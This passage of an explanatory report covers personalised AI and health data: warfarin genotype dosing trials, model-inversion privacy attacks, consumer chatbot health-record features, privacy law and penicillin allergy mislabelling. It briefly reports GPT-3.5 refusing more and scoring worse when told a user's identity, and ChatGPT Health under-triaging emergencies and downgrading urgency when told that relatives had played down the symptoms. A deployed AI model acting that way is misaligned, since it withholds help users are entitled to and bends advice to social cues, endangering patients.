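Language models can also perform worse when told who the user is. In *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024) told several models that the user had one of 31 identities, such as Muslim, Democrat or senior citizen. Most of these identities lowered GPT-3.5's scores on general knowledge and school mathematics, even though the user's identity doesn't affect the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Every identity made GPT-3.5 answer fewer unsafe requests. All the models are from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the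 effect in current models is unknown.

### Genotype and the dose of warfarin

A gene variant is more directly connected to treatment than race is, and for warfarin, researchers have tested its value in randomised trials. Too little warfarin leaves a patient at risk of clots and strokes, and too much causes bleeding. Doctors monitor the dose with a blood test, the international normalised ratio (INR), which rises as blood takes longer to clot. The usual target is between 2 and 3.

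The right dose of warfarin depends heavily on two genes. CYP2C9 codes for an enzyme that breaks the drug down, and VKORC1 codes for the protein it acts on. *Use of pharmacogenetic and clinical factors to predict the therapeutic dose* (2008) estimates that the required dose falls by 28% for each copy of a common VKORC1 variant, 33% for each copy of one CYP2C9 variant, and 7% for each decade of age. For example, a patient who would otherwise need 35 mg a week would need about 12 mg (35 × 0.72 × 0.72 × 0.67) with two copies of the VKORC1 variant and one of the CYP2C9 variant.

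In *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009), the International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium used data from 4,043 patients to compare a dosing formula based on clinical facts with one that also used genotype. According to Relias Media's *Individualization with pharmacogenetics*, the formula with genotype correctly identified 49.4% of patients who needed a low dose (21 mg a week or less), compared with 33.3% for the clinical formula. For patients who needed a high dose (49 mg a week or more), the share rose from 7.2% to 24.8%.

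These are large gains for patients whom a standard dose would harm, but the better formula still failed to identify half of the first group and three quarters of the second. *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants* reports that genes and the other known factors explain only about half of the variation in dose. According to the same review, the FDA added genotype information to warfarin's label in 2007, but in 2009 the agency that runs Medicare declined to pay for routine testing because it saw too little proof that the test improved patients' health.

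### Three trials

Two trials published in 2013 were supposed to provide that proof, but they disagreed. In the European EU-PACT trial, Pirmohamed and colleagues assigned 455 patients to a genotype-based formula or to a fixed loading dose. *Pharmacogenetics in the Treatment of Cardiovascular Diseases and Its Current Progress* reports that over 12 weeks, patients in the genotype group spent 67.4% of the time in the target INR range, compared with 60.3% in the other group. They also reached the range in 21 days on average instead of 29.

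In the American COAG trial, Kimmel and colleagues assigned 1,015 patients to warfarin dosing by a formula that used either clinical facts and genotype or clinical facts alone. After four weeks, the two groups had spent almost the same share of time in the therapeutic range, 45.2% with genotype and 45.4% without.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the trials' different comparisons. EU-PACT compared a formula with a fixed schedule, so its 7-point difference includes whatever the clinical facts contributed. *Statistical design of personalized medicine interventions* describes COAG's design, in which the two groups differed only in the use of genotype. COAG therefore better measures how much genotype adds, and over the first four weeks it added nothing on average.

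The effect differed between groups. Black patients, about a quarter of the participants, spent 35.2% of the time in range with the genotype formula and 43.5% without it. Other patients spent 48.8% of the time in range with the formula and 46.1% without it, a slight apparent benefit that could be due to chance. In Suriyakumar and colleagues' terms, the formula failed the rationality condition for Black patients, and here the evidence came from a randomised trial.

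A likely reason is that COAG tested for variants that are common in people of European descent. *Pharmacogenomics of CYP2C9* notes that the best-known variants that slow warfarin's breakdown are rarer in most other populations. Some Black patients carry different variants with a similar effect. The formula would assign them the dose for someone who breaks the drug down normally, which would be too high. A result of "no variant found" was accurate for the variants tested, but it was less informative for Black patients than for white ones. The dosing table on the FDA's label also leaves out some genetic variants that may affect the dose, according to *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress*.

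The GIFT trial (Gage and colleagues, 2017) compared the same two kinds of formula in about 1,600 patients aged 65 or over who were having a hip or knee replaced. It counted major bleeding, an INR of 4 or more, blood clots and deaths. At least one of these occurred in 10.8% of patients whose formula included genotype and 14.7% of those whose formula didn't. Much of the difference came from high INR readings, which signal a risk of bleeding but aren't injuries themselves. Nobody died. About nine in ten participants were white, so GIFT is good evidence that genotype can help older white surgical patients, but it doesn't overturn COAG's result for Black patients.

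Genotyping also seems to work outside trials. In *Implementation of genotype-guided dosing of warfarin with point-of-care genetic testing*, patients at three British clinics that used genotype-guided dosing spent 62.7% of the time in the therapeutic range, compared with 55.3% at three matched clinics that used routine dosing. As in EU-PACT, the comparison doesn't separate the value of the genotype from that of the formula, and here patients weren't assigned at random.

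### Working back from the dose to the genes

A formula that predicts a dose from a patient's genes can also be used to infer the genes from the dose. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) did this in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* with a warfarin model trained on the consortium's data. They assumed that somebody knows a patient's stable dose, age, weight and other basic facts, but not the genotype. That person can estimate the genotype by comparing the real dose with the dose the formula gives for each possible genotype, and by taking into account how common each genotype is.

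With the 2008 estimates, for example, a patient who would need 35 mg with no copies of the VKORC1 variant would need about 25 mg with one and 18 mg with two. If he takes 19 mg, he probably has two copies. The guess can easily be wrong, because much of the variation in dose has other causes. Using this method, which they called *model inversion*, Fredrikson and colleagues predicted genetic markers up to 22% more accurately than by guessing from how common each marker was.

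They then tried to prevent it with *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one person's record can change the output of an analysis. A randomised method M has this property if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The number ε is called the privacy budget and is unrelated to the ε in the testing formula above. At ε = 0.1, including one person's record can make an output at most about 1.1 times as likely, and at ε = 1, at most about 2.7 times. Developers usually meet the condition by adding random noise during training, and a smaller ε requires more noise.

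Noise in a dosing formula leads to wrong doses. Fredrikson and colleagues simulated clinical trials in which noisy formulas set the dose, and estimated how the resulting INR values (a measure of how long blood takes to clot) would affect patients. When the privacy budget was small enough to block the inference, the simulated patients faced higher risks of bleeding, stroke and death. The size of these risks depends on the simulation and on the privacy methods of the time.

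### Whose secret the formula reveals

Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, objected to this account in his essay *Statistical inference considered harmful* (2016). The formula expresses a true relation between genes and dose, so anyone who knows a patient's dose can use it to guess his genotype, even if he was never in the study. McSherry therefore considers this ordinary statistical inference rather than a leak about the participants. Differential privacy guarantees only that taking part makes little difference to what others can learn, and it was never meant to hide facts about people in general.

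If McSherry is right, the trade-off in the simulated trials was unavoidable. The inference and the treatment both rely on the formula's connection between genotype and dose, so noise that destroys the connection ruins both. With a much larger dataset, developers could meet the same privacy guarantee with less noise, which would make both the doses and the guesses about genotype accurate again.

His objection doesn't cover one of Fredrikson and colleagues' findings. Their inference was about 4% more accurate for patients whose records had trained the model than for other patients, so the model did reveal a little about the patients in its training data in particular. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2018), Yeom, Fredrikson and colleagues measured the risk by this difference, which in effect accepts McSherry's distinction. In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022),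 Jayaraman and Evans found that people who could only query a model rarely learned anything about its training records that they couldn't have inferred without the model, though people who could inspect its internal workings sometimes did.

Protecting participants may reduce accuracy much less than the warfarin simulations suggest. Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, found that even very large privacy budgets, which require little noise, stopped attempts to reconstruct training images while barely reducing accuracy. This protection wouldn't stop an employer who knows a patient's warfarin dose from guessing his genotype. To prevent that, the clinic has to keep the dose confidential.

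## Health details given to a consumer chatbot

A clinic must by law keep a patient's warfarin dose confidential. The patient can now give that dose, along with the rest of his medical record, to a chatbot company that the main US health privacy law doesn't cover. In return, the chatbot may flag a recipe or supplement that is a bad idea for him.

OpenAI announced a service of this kind in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* on January 7, 2026. Anthropic announced similar connections for its chatbot Claude the same month.

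### From a separate space to every conversation

In the January version of ChatGPT Health, users could connect US medical records, Apple Health data and apps such as MyFitnessPal. OpenAI stored health chats, files and memories separately from the rest of ChatGPT and did not train its models on health conversations. ChatGPT could use information from ordinary chats to answer a health question, but it couldn't use anything from the health space in an ordinary chat.

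This separation protected users' privacy but kept the profile out of conversations where it mattered. Someone could connect a record that listed a nut allergy, ask for a curry recipe in an ordinary chat, and get an answer generated without access to that record. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), people with access to the separate space had more than 70% of their health-related conversations outside it. OpenAI gives the example of someone planning meals around a food allergy.

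OpenAI removed the barrier on July 23, when it began offering the service to adults across the US. ChatGPT can now use connected data in any conversation if the user allows it. At first, it asked for permission each time by default. In September, according to one edition of OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, the default for new connections became a general setting called "Allow low-risk actions". The menu lists this setting after "Allow read actions", so it presumably lets ChatGPT read the data without asking. That makes it less likely that ChatGPT will miss a hazard because the user dismissed a permission request, but the user may not realise that ChatGPT has read his medical record to answer a question about dinner.

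OpenAI also changed its promise about training. In July, it said it would not train on connected records or on conversations that used them, whatever the user's settings. A later edition of OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* limits this promise to the synced data. OpenAI can use conversations that refer to the data if a general setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on, though the user can turn it off. If ChatGPT writes "avoid the satay, because you are allergic to peanuts", OpenAI may train on that sentence, but not on the medical record itself. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated June 29, still excludes such conversations by default, so the two documents don't match.

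### Access and deletion

Under the privacy notice, a limited number of OpenAI's staff and contractors may see health data to improve the safety of its models, unless the user has opted out. OpenAI may also disclose data to comply with the law or as part of a business deal. The company says it doesn't sell users' personal data.

When a user disconnects an account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days. Anything ChatGPT has already repeated in a conversation remains until the user deletes that conversation. ChatGPT can also form memories from conversations that use health data, though not directly from the records. To remove every mention of an allergy, a user may therefore have to disconnect the account, delete the conversation and delete the memory.

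Courts can also delay deletion. In May 2025, a US judge hearing the *New York Times*' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to remove. The order covered consumers' questions about their illnesses, even though the case wasn't about health. OpenAI's obligation to keep new chats ended that September.

Anthropic lets paying users in the US connect Claude to their health records through a company called HealthEx. Anthropic's *Using the HealthEx Connector in Claude* says that Claude retrieves only the data it needs for each question, and that Anthropic never trains on chats that use the connector. Users must prove their identity with a selfie and a government document. Their consent lasts up to a year, and they can withdraw it at any time. Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* (2026) allows the company to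 use aggregated health data to develop and improve its services.

| | ChatGPT, January 2026 | ChatGPT, later terms | Claude with HealthEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in other conversations | None | Any conversation, with permission | Fetched again when a question needs it |
| Training | Health chats excluded | Synced data excluded, chats about it depend on a setting | Chats that use the connector excluded |
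| Memory | Kept within the health space | Formed from chats, not directly from records | Designed not to reuse sensitive health data |
| Ending access | Disconnect at any time | Synced data deleted within 30 days, chats stay | Disconnect at any time, deletion on request |

Connected health records belong to the user, who isn't always the person the answer affects. OpenAI tells people to use a separate account or project for anyone else's information. If a father asks in his usual account what to cook for his daughter and doesn't mention her allergy, ChatGPT may use his records to judge whether the meal is safe for her.

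Even the right person's record can be out of date. OpenAI warns that a medicine may remain listed after the patient stops taking it. Users can correct their conditions, medicines and family history within ChatGPT, but this doesn't change the hospital's record. The profile therefore combines medical records and self-reports, and the two can contradict each other.

### How good the answers are

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested whether ChatGPT Health could tell how urgently someone needs care. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers tested each in 16 variations, for a total of 960 answers. In 52% of emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. For example, it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to seek care within 24 to 48 hours.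 It handled strokes and anaphylaxis correctly. It also recommended overly urgent care in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, an AAFP summary for family doctors.

In borderline cases, mentioning that family or friends had played down the symptoms also raised the odds that the system would change its recommendation, by a factor of 11.7 (margin of error 3.7 to 36.6). Most of the changes were towards less urgent care. If the chance of a change were otherwise 5% (an invented figure), that factor would raise it to about 38%. Parents who think a child is exaggerating could therefore get less urgent advice, even if they describe the symptoms accurately.

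The test used written cases, so it doesn't show whether connected records improve the answers. Newer models may do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested ChatGPT-5.5 on questions about breathing problems. The model recommended care that was not urgent enough in 7 of 150 answers, including 4 of the 50 for high-risk cases. That study covered different illnesses and didn't use the health service, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

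CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* links to the outlet's report on a man who is suing OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT that he says was bad.

### What a recipe request reveals

A user can reveal an illness without naming it or connecting any records. A request for meals low in potassium and phosphate suggests kidney disease. A request for halal meals to eat before dawn and after sunset likewise suggests that the user is a Muslim fasting for Ramadan. The EU Court of Justice recognised this problem in a 2017 opinion on sharing airline booking data with Canada, noting that such data can reveal passengers' eating habits and state of health.

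A single restriction usually reveals little, but a combination can reveal a lot. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's users are pregnant, and that 90% of pregnant users and 30% of the others want dinner ideas without alcohol. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone who asks for this is pregnant is

0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 6%

Suppose the request also excludes raw fish, soft cheese and liver. If 30% of pregnant users and 1 in 1,000 others would ask for that combination, the chance that the user is pregnant rises to about 86%. These rates are invented, but they illustrate how a request can still reveal a pregnancy after the word "pregnant" is removed. The chatbot needs to know the restrictions to suggest a safe dinner, so the user can't withhold them and still get a useful answer.

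### European law

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, prohibits companies from processing data about a person's health, or data that reveal religious beliefs, unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is the exception that best fits a consumer app. OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT Health in the EU when the product launched, but users there can still mention an allergy in an ordinary chat, and Article 9 applies to that too.

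In its *Lindenapotheke* judgment (C-21/23, 2024), the Court of Justice decided how directly data must reveal an illness to count as health data. A German pharmacist had sued a competitor who sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines through Amazon without asking customers to consent to the use of their health data. An order contained the customer's name, delivery address and choice of medicine.

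The Court's adviser, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, had argued that these weren't health data, because a customer may buy a painkiller for a relative or just to have at home, so the order supports only a hypothetical conclusion about anyone's health. The Court disagreed, holding that a probable link between the customer and the medicine is enough and that even an order for somebody else may reveal something about an identifiable person.

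The judgment concerned medicines, but the same reasoning would probably cover a request for low-potassium meals. It also creates a difficulty for proxy reports. If a host tells a chatbot that a named colleague has coeliac disease, the GDPR doesn't apply to the host, who is acting privately, but it does apply to the chatbot company, which is processing the health data of someone who hasn't consented. The host can't consent for the colleague, as a parent usually can for a small child. Writing "one guest" instead of the colleague's name largely avoids the problem, and the menu will be just as safe.

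### American law

In the United States, legal protection for health data depends mainly on who holds it. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Axios that companies outside these categories set their own rules for health data (*OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate*, 2026). When a patient copies his hospital record into ChatGPT, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but not OpenAI's. OpenAI sells hospitals separate products that support HIPAA compliance.

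Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told The Record that ChatGPT is "only bound by its own disclosures and promises". These promises have some legal force because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. In 2023 it fined GoodRx, a drug discount service, $1.5 million for failing to report that it had shared users' health data with advertisers without authorisation. But a company has more freedom if it announces a change in its terms, and OpenAI changed its promise about training within months.

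Washington State's My Health My Data Act (2023) fills part of the gap. A company may collect health data only with the consumer's consent or as far as needed to provide what the consumer asked for. Sharing the data for other purposes requires separate consent, and selling them requires a signed authorisation. Consumers can have their data deleted and can sue. OpenAI acknowledges in its notice that data from its health features may fall under this law and a similar one in Nevada.

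The Act also covers health information that a company infers from other data. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that uses purchases to calculate how likely a shopper is to be pregnant. Ordinary purchases aren't health data under the guidance if the company draws no such conclusion from them. Under European law after *Lindenapotheke*, it is enough that somebody could infer health information from the data. A list of foods to avoid might therefore be health data in Germany as soon as the user sends it, but in Washington State only once the company uses it to identify a pregnancy or an illness.

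### Why people leave things out

People already withhold facts from doctors, who are bound to secrecy. In *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information to Clinicians*, Levy and colleagues (2018) surveyed two online samples of US adults, about 4,500 in all. They asked whether people had ever avoided telling a clinician any of seven kinds of facts, such as having an unhealthy diet or taking someone else's medicine. In the younger sample, 81% had withheld at least one, as had 61% in the older sample. Among those who had, the most common reason was not wanting to be judged or lectured, which 82% of the younger group and 64% of the older group gave.

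Concerns about privacy or data security are a less common reason for withholding health information. Agaku and colleagues (2014) used a national US survey and found that about 12% of adults had at some point withheld something from a provider for this reason. Both surveys relied on people's memory of what they had withheld, and neither measured whether withholding it harmed them.

Lucas, Gratch and colleagues (2014) had 239 people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. Those who believed a computer controlled it were less afraid to disclose things about themselves than those who believed a person controlled it. Embarrassment may therefore keep fewer people from telling a chatbot about a drinking problem than from telling a person. But the company that runs the chatbot keeps a written record and owes them no medical confidentiality, so people who worry about their data have more reason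 to stay silent.

Many omissions are unintentional. In Benton (2026), *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*, the physician Jordan Dale says that chatbots answer poorly when patients leave out context. He wants patients to show him the conversation, which gives a doctor a chance to notice what is missing.

In the kitchen example, a user's reluctance to share a health detail can lead the chatbot to miss a hazard. Suppose a man with a nut allergy thinks there is a 2% chance that a chatbot will recommend a dish with nuts he doesn't notice. If a reaction would do 100 units of harm, he expects 2 units of harm from not mentioning his allergy. If typing it feels like a burden of 5 units, he says nothing. But if the real chance is 10%, the expected harm is 10 units, and he has made the wrong choice without knowing it. Warning him about the risk would help, but so would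 reducing the burden of disclosure from 5 units to 1.

### Asking for fewer facts

A chatbot can limit how much health information people disclose by asking only for facts that would change its answer. Someone who asks about plain rice doesn't have to mention a nut allergy. Anthropic's *HealthEx* lists separate tools for retrieving allergies, medicines, conditions and test results, so Claude can check for a nut allergy without opening the patient's psychiatric history.

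The model has to decide which facts matter before it has seen them. If a user asks about a grapefruit salad, a model that retrieves only the allergy list may miss a danger in the list of medicines, because grapefruit can raise the level of some cholesterol drugs in the blood. Reading the full record would avoid this mistake but expose everything in it. For items with many known interactions, a sensible compromise is to retrieve both lists and nothing else.

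A chatbot can also answer without asking anything, by stating whom the food would harm: "Don't eat this if you are allergic to peanuts or take warfarin." This works like an allergen label, and the user discloses only his interest in the dish. It fails when the list of exceptions is long or the user doesn't know which medicines he takes. It also doesn't help with a request for a week of suitable meals, because the chatbot has to know what to leave out.

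### Using a fact once

A system can use information about a user's allergy to answer one question and then discard the information. ChatGPT's Temporary Chat, which creates no memories, is partly designed for this, but the user has to state the allergy again in every new conversation. Someone who asks 200 food questions a year and forgets to mention his allergy in 5% of them will get 10 answers that don't account for it. Most of the dishes in those answers will be harmless to him, but a stored profile would have supplied the allergy in all 10 cases.

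Users also can't see whether a company has deleted their data. Apple tries to address this with Private Cloud Compute, servers that process requests from its devices and are designed to keep no user data afterwards. Apple publishes the software images so that outside researchers can check them. This is better evidence than a promise in a privacy notice, though most users have to rely on the researchers.

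A user can compromise by letting the chatbot store only the facts that would be most dangerous to omit. He might let it remember a severe peanut allergy, because the allergy could kill him and is hardly embarrassing, but mention an antidepressant only when he asks about medicines. He would then have less protection against interactions between the antidepressant and food or supplements.

### Keeping the record on the phone

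The third approach is to run the model on the user's own device, so the profile never reaches a company. Eric Yang, who runs an AI lab called Gradient, asks in City AM's *Big Tech wants to access your health records* why a health service should require people to upload records to a central platform. He has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair for simple checks, because comparing a list of ingredients with a list of allergies takes very little computing power.

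A phone can run only a small model, which reduces accuracy more on harder judgments. In Khosravi and colleagues' test on invented patients, Qwen3-4B, which is small enough for a recent phone, caught about as many unsafe prescriptions as the larger Qwen3-14B but raised more than twice as many false alarms.

A local model may also need to look things up. If it searches the web for "miso soup" together with the name of an antidepressant, the search company learns about the medicine. The phone can avoid this by downloading the food's full list of interactions and comparing it with the profile locally, but this uses more data and the list may be out of date.

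Keeping everything on the phone also makes the record easier to lose, and it doesn't protect a user from people who can unlock the device. For a teenager hiding a pregnancy from her parents, a record on a shared family tablet could be more dangerous than one on a company's server.

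## Penicillin allergy records that are often wrong

Many patients tell doctors and chatbots about an allergy they don't have, and nearly all of them believe they have it. Penicillin is the best-measured example because a doctor can check the report by giving the patient a dose and watching for a reaction.

About 10% of US adults report a penicillin allergy, according to Petrak, Shankaran and colleagues (2023) in *Successful Inpatient Penicillin Delabeling in Minimal and Low Risk Penicillin Allergic Patients*. *Prolonged versus single dose in penicillin oral challenge testing* gives the share of hospital patients with a recorded penicillin allergy as about 10% in Australia, 5% in Denmark and 3.2% in South Africa.

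Su, Belmont and colleagues (2026) estimate that more than 95% of patients with a recorded penicillin allergy can tolerate penicillin (*Evaluating penicillin allergy clinical decision-making tools to enhance penicillin allergy delabeling*). Other estimates range from about 90% to 99%, partly because researchers test different kinds of patients. An untested penicillin allergy entry in a patient's profile is therefore probably false.

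### How a wrong record begins

At least three quarters of these records begin by the age of three, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *world first clinical trial to help millions with penicillin allergies* (2023). Typically, a child with a viral infection takes penicillin and gets a rash. The virus causes the rash, but the parents or the doctor blame the drug. When the child grows up, they repeat their parents' report as their own.

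Other records describe side effects that don't involve the immune system, such as nausea, diarrhoea or a headache. Some patients have never reacted to penicillin and have the record only because a relative is allergic.

A correct record can also become wrong over time. About 80% of patients with an immediate penicillin allergy lose it within ten years, according to Blumenthal, Lu and colleagues (2018) in *Risk of meticillin resistant Staphylococcus aureus and Clostridium difficile*. If the same share of the remaining allergies disappears each year, about half are gone after 4.3 years, but the entry stays in the record.

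A doctor's confidence in an allergy record is weak evidence that the record is true. Family doctors had rated nearly nine in ten new penicillin allergies as at least "likely" in the British records that Blumenthal and colleagues studied. According to *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling*, 30 to 50% of allergy entries also lack the details the next doctor needs to judge the risk.

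### What acting on the record costs

A patient who can't have penicillin usually gets another antibiotic, often one that kills a wider range of bacteria. Blumenthal and colleagues examined whether these patients were later more likely to get MRSA or *C. difficile*, two dangerous bacteria. MRSA is a form of *Staphylococcus aureus* that resists many common antibiotics. *C. difficile* causes severe diarrhoea and can overgrow when antibiotics disrupt other gut bacteria.

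One study used the records of British general practices from 1995 to 2015. It matched 64,141 adults with a newly recorded penicillin allergy by age, sex and date with 237,258 adults who had recently taken penicillin without being recorded as allergic. None had a previous diagnosis of MRSA or *C. difficile*. The average follow-up was about six years.

The results in the table are adjusted for other illnesses, earlier antibiotic use, hospital admissions and similar differences. A hazard ratio of 1.69 means that, at any given time, patients with the allergy record developed the condition at 1.69 times the rate of those without it.

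| | MRSA | *C. difficile* |
|---|---|---|
| Cases among patients with the record | 442 | 442 |
| Cases among the matched patients | 923 | 1,246 |
| Hazard ratio (margin of error) | 1.69 (1.51 to 1.90) | 1.26 (1.12 to 1.40) |
| Extra cases per 100,000 patients a year | 49 | 27 |
| Share of the extra risk explained by substitute antibiotics | 55% | 35% |

Patients with a penicillin allergy record received about four times as many prescriptions for macrolides and clindamycin, and twice as many for fluoroquinolones. All of these drugs raised the risk of both conditions.

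The extra risk to one patient in one year is small. The two differences add up to 76 cases per 100,000 patients a year, or about one case for every 1,300 patients. But people who get the record as toddlers may keep it for life. If the extra risk stayed the same, about one in 130 patients would have an extra case within ten years. Some people counted as MRSA cases carried the bacterium without being ill.

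Allergy records were not assigned at random, so patients with the record may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. But other research has found similar associations. *A rapid literature review of the impact of penicillin allergy* found an association with MRSA in 11 of 13 studies. *Improving antimicrobial stewardship with penicillin allergy testing* describes a study of 8,385 surgical patients in which those with the record had 50% higher odds of an infected wound, and the choice of antibiotic explained the whole difference.

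A system that acts on every reported allergy therefore replaces the risk of an allergic reaction with other risks. In the kitchen example, a diner who wrongly reported a nut allergy only missed a dish, but a patient with an infection still needs an antibiotic, and the substitute may be worse for him.

Tests of prescription software don't measure this harm. Khosravi and colleagues' guardrails, for example, were tested on invented patients whose profiles were accurate by design, so flagging a penicillin-type drug counted as correct whenever the profile listed the allergy. If only 5% of real patients with this allergy on record are allergic, 19 out of 20 such flags would be false alarms, even from a model with a perfect test score.

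### The PEN-FAST score

Doctors can't send everyone with a penicillin allergy on record to an allergist, so they need a way to identify low-risk patients. In *Development and Validation of a Penicillin Allergy Clinical Decision Rule* (2020), Trubiano, Vogrin and colleagues developed a score called PEN-FAST using data from 622 Australian patients who had taken allergy tests. They checked it on 945 patients from Sydney, Perth and Nashville.

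PEN stands for the reported penicillin allergy, and the other letters stand for the items that earn points. The last column shows the points for a patient from Su and colleagues' study who had needed epinephrine for anaphylaxis more than 30 years earlier.

| Item | Points | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| F: reaction five years ago or less | 2 | 0 |
| A or S: anaphylaxis, angioedema (deep swelling) or a severe skin reaction | 2 | 2 |
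| T: reaction needed treatment, or nobody knows | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 3 |

*Drug allergy* puts the chance of a positive test below 1% for a score of 0, about 5% for 1 or 2, about 20% for 3, and about 50% for 4 or 5. This patient's score of 3 was just above the low-risk range. The skin test was negative, but half an hour after a 50 mg dose of amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, the patient developed hives and itching. Antihistamines relieved the symptoms. So a penicillin allergy can last for decades, and a skin test can miss it.

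By contrast, a 40-year-old woman who had an untreated rash at age three would score 0. If nobody remembered whether she had needed treatment, she would score 1 and still count as low-risk.

In Trubiano and colleagues' study of 622 patients, 460 scored below 3, and 17 of these (3.7%) tested positive. But *Effectiveness, barriers, and facilitating factors of strategies for active delabeling of patients* reports that only 58 of the 622 tested positive, so the low-risk group contained 29% of the confirmed allergies. A low score means that patients can try a dose while someone is there to treat a reaction. If it meant that they could take penicillin at home, the 29% would be alarming.

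The score may work less well for other populations. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (Elkhalifa, Devey and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in Asian patients in which a low score still indicated a low risk of allergy, but the score separated allergic from non-allergic patients only modestly. The evidence for using it in children is also less settled, although most penicillin allergy records date from childhood.

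### A dose with or without a skin test

The traditional way to correct a record is to prick the skin with penicillin, inject a little into the skin if nothing happens, and then give a dose by mouth. Blumenthal and colleagues put the cost at about $220 in 2016 and the time at less than three hours. Even so, fewer than 0.1% of patients with a recorded penicillin allergy are tested to confirm it.

The PALACE trial tested whether low-risk patients can skip the skin test. Copaescu, Vogrin and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Efficacy of a Clinical Decision Rule to Enable Direct Oral Challenge*. Six specialist centres in the United States, Canada and Australia recruited adults with a PEN-FAST score below 3. The analysis included 187 patients who went straight to a dose by mouth and 190 who had a skin test first.

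One patient in each group had an allergic reaction within an hour. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the direct dose if it could plausibly cause at most 5 percentage points more reactions than the standard method, and the upper limit was 1.24 points. Over the next five days, 9 patients in the direct group and 10 in the standard group had milder or delayed immune reactions. None of the reactions was serious.

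The trial was too small to rule out rare serious reactions. Even if none occurs in 377 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 0.8%. Most participants scored 0 or 1, so the result is less informative about patients who score 2, such as someone with an untreated rash from last year.

A negative test doesn't always change the patient's belief. Su and colleagues followed up 54 patients who had tested negative, and 5 were still avoiding penicillin, although they said they had understood the instructions. If one of them tells a new doctor or a chatbot that he is allergic, the false allergy is back in a profile. *Risk of Self-Reported Penicillin Allergy Despite Removal of Penicillin Allergy Label* notes that allergy records can also reappear in error after a successful test.

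### Software that looks for wrong records

Hospitals rarely correct these records unless someone looks for them. *Introduction of a penicillin allergy de-labelling program with direct oral challenge* reports that staff removed the allergy record of only three patients, or 1.5%, in one hospital programme's comparison group. Elkhalifa and colleagues review software that could help find such records. In a 2025 study, for example, Jiang and colleagues used a deep-learning model to identify low-risk hospital patients so that staff could offer them a test before they went home.

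Other programs try to predict who is really allergic. The review cites a neural network that correctly identified 89.5% of patients with a true allergy to penicillin or related drugs, and 86.1% of those without one. In Trubiano and colleagues' original patients, a PEN-FAST cutoff of 3 correctly identified about 71% of those with a true allergy and 79% of those without one.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients with a penicillin allergy record are truly allergic. At these rates, PEN-FAST would class about 761 patients as low-risk, including 15 who are allergic, and the neural network would class about 823 as low-risk, including 5 who are allergic. This comparison overstates the network's advantage if its patients were easier to classify. Elkhalifa and colleagues also warn that such models are usually built on small datasets from a single hospital.

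Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, as it was for the food questions, because a program that cleared all 1,000 patients would be right 95% of the time. A model trained on existing records tends to make the opposite error, labeling patients allergic when they aren't, because it learns from the false allergies as if they were true.

Language models can help by finding details that are missing from the allergy field. A clinic letter may describe a mild rash at age five when the field lists only "penicillin". In evaluations cited in the review, language models identified clinical findings in notes with at least 90% accuracy and extracted data from synthetic records with more than 98% accuracy, but neither figure is for penicillin allergies. A model can also invent a reaction, or a reassuring history, when the record has little detail. Elkhalifa and colleagues therefore want every summary to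 link to the original note, and a clinician to approve any change.

Several of the review's authors developed an allergy app, but they acknowledge that the evidence is weak. Most studies used past records from one hospital and measured how well a model classified patients, without checking whether anyone got a better antibiotic. Larger datasets may help researchers check this. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) contains allergy details from nearly 170,000 hospital admissions, which researchers can link to later prescriptions and infections. However, it has no test results, so researchers can't tell which allergies were real.

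### Food allergies

People also over-report food allergies. Gupta, Warren and colleagues (2019) surveyed 40,443 adults in 2015 and 2016 for *Prevalence and Severity of Food Allergies Among US Adults*. An estimated 19.0% of US adults believed they had a food allergy, but only 10.8% described a convincing one.

To count as convincing, the worst reaction had to include at least one symptom from a strict list, such as hives, throat tightening, vomiting or fainting. Gupta and colleagues excluded reactions that looked like a food intolerance, or like the itchy mouth that some people with pollen allergies get from raw fruit, even if the respondent said that a doctor had diagnosed the allergy.

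The survey didn't test anyone, so both figures are self-reported, and the true share is probably below 10.8%. *IgE-mediated food allergy throughout life* cites an analysis in which up to 15 times as many people reported a food allergy as had one confirmed by eating the food under supervision. Some people without a confirmed allergy may have had another problem with the food, so they may still be better off avoiding it.

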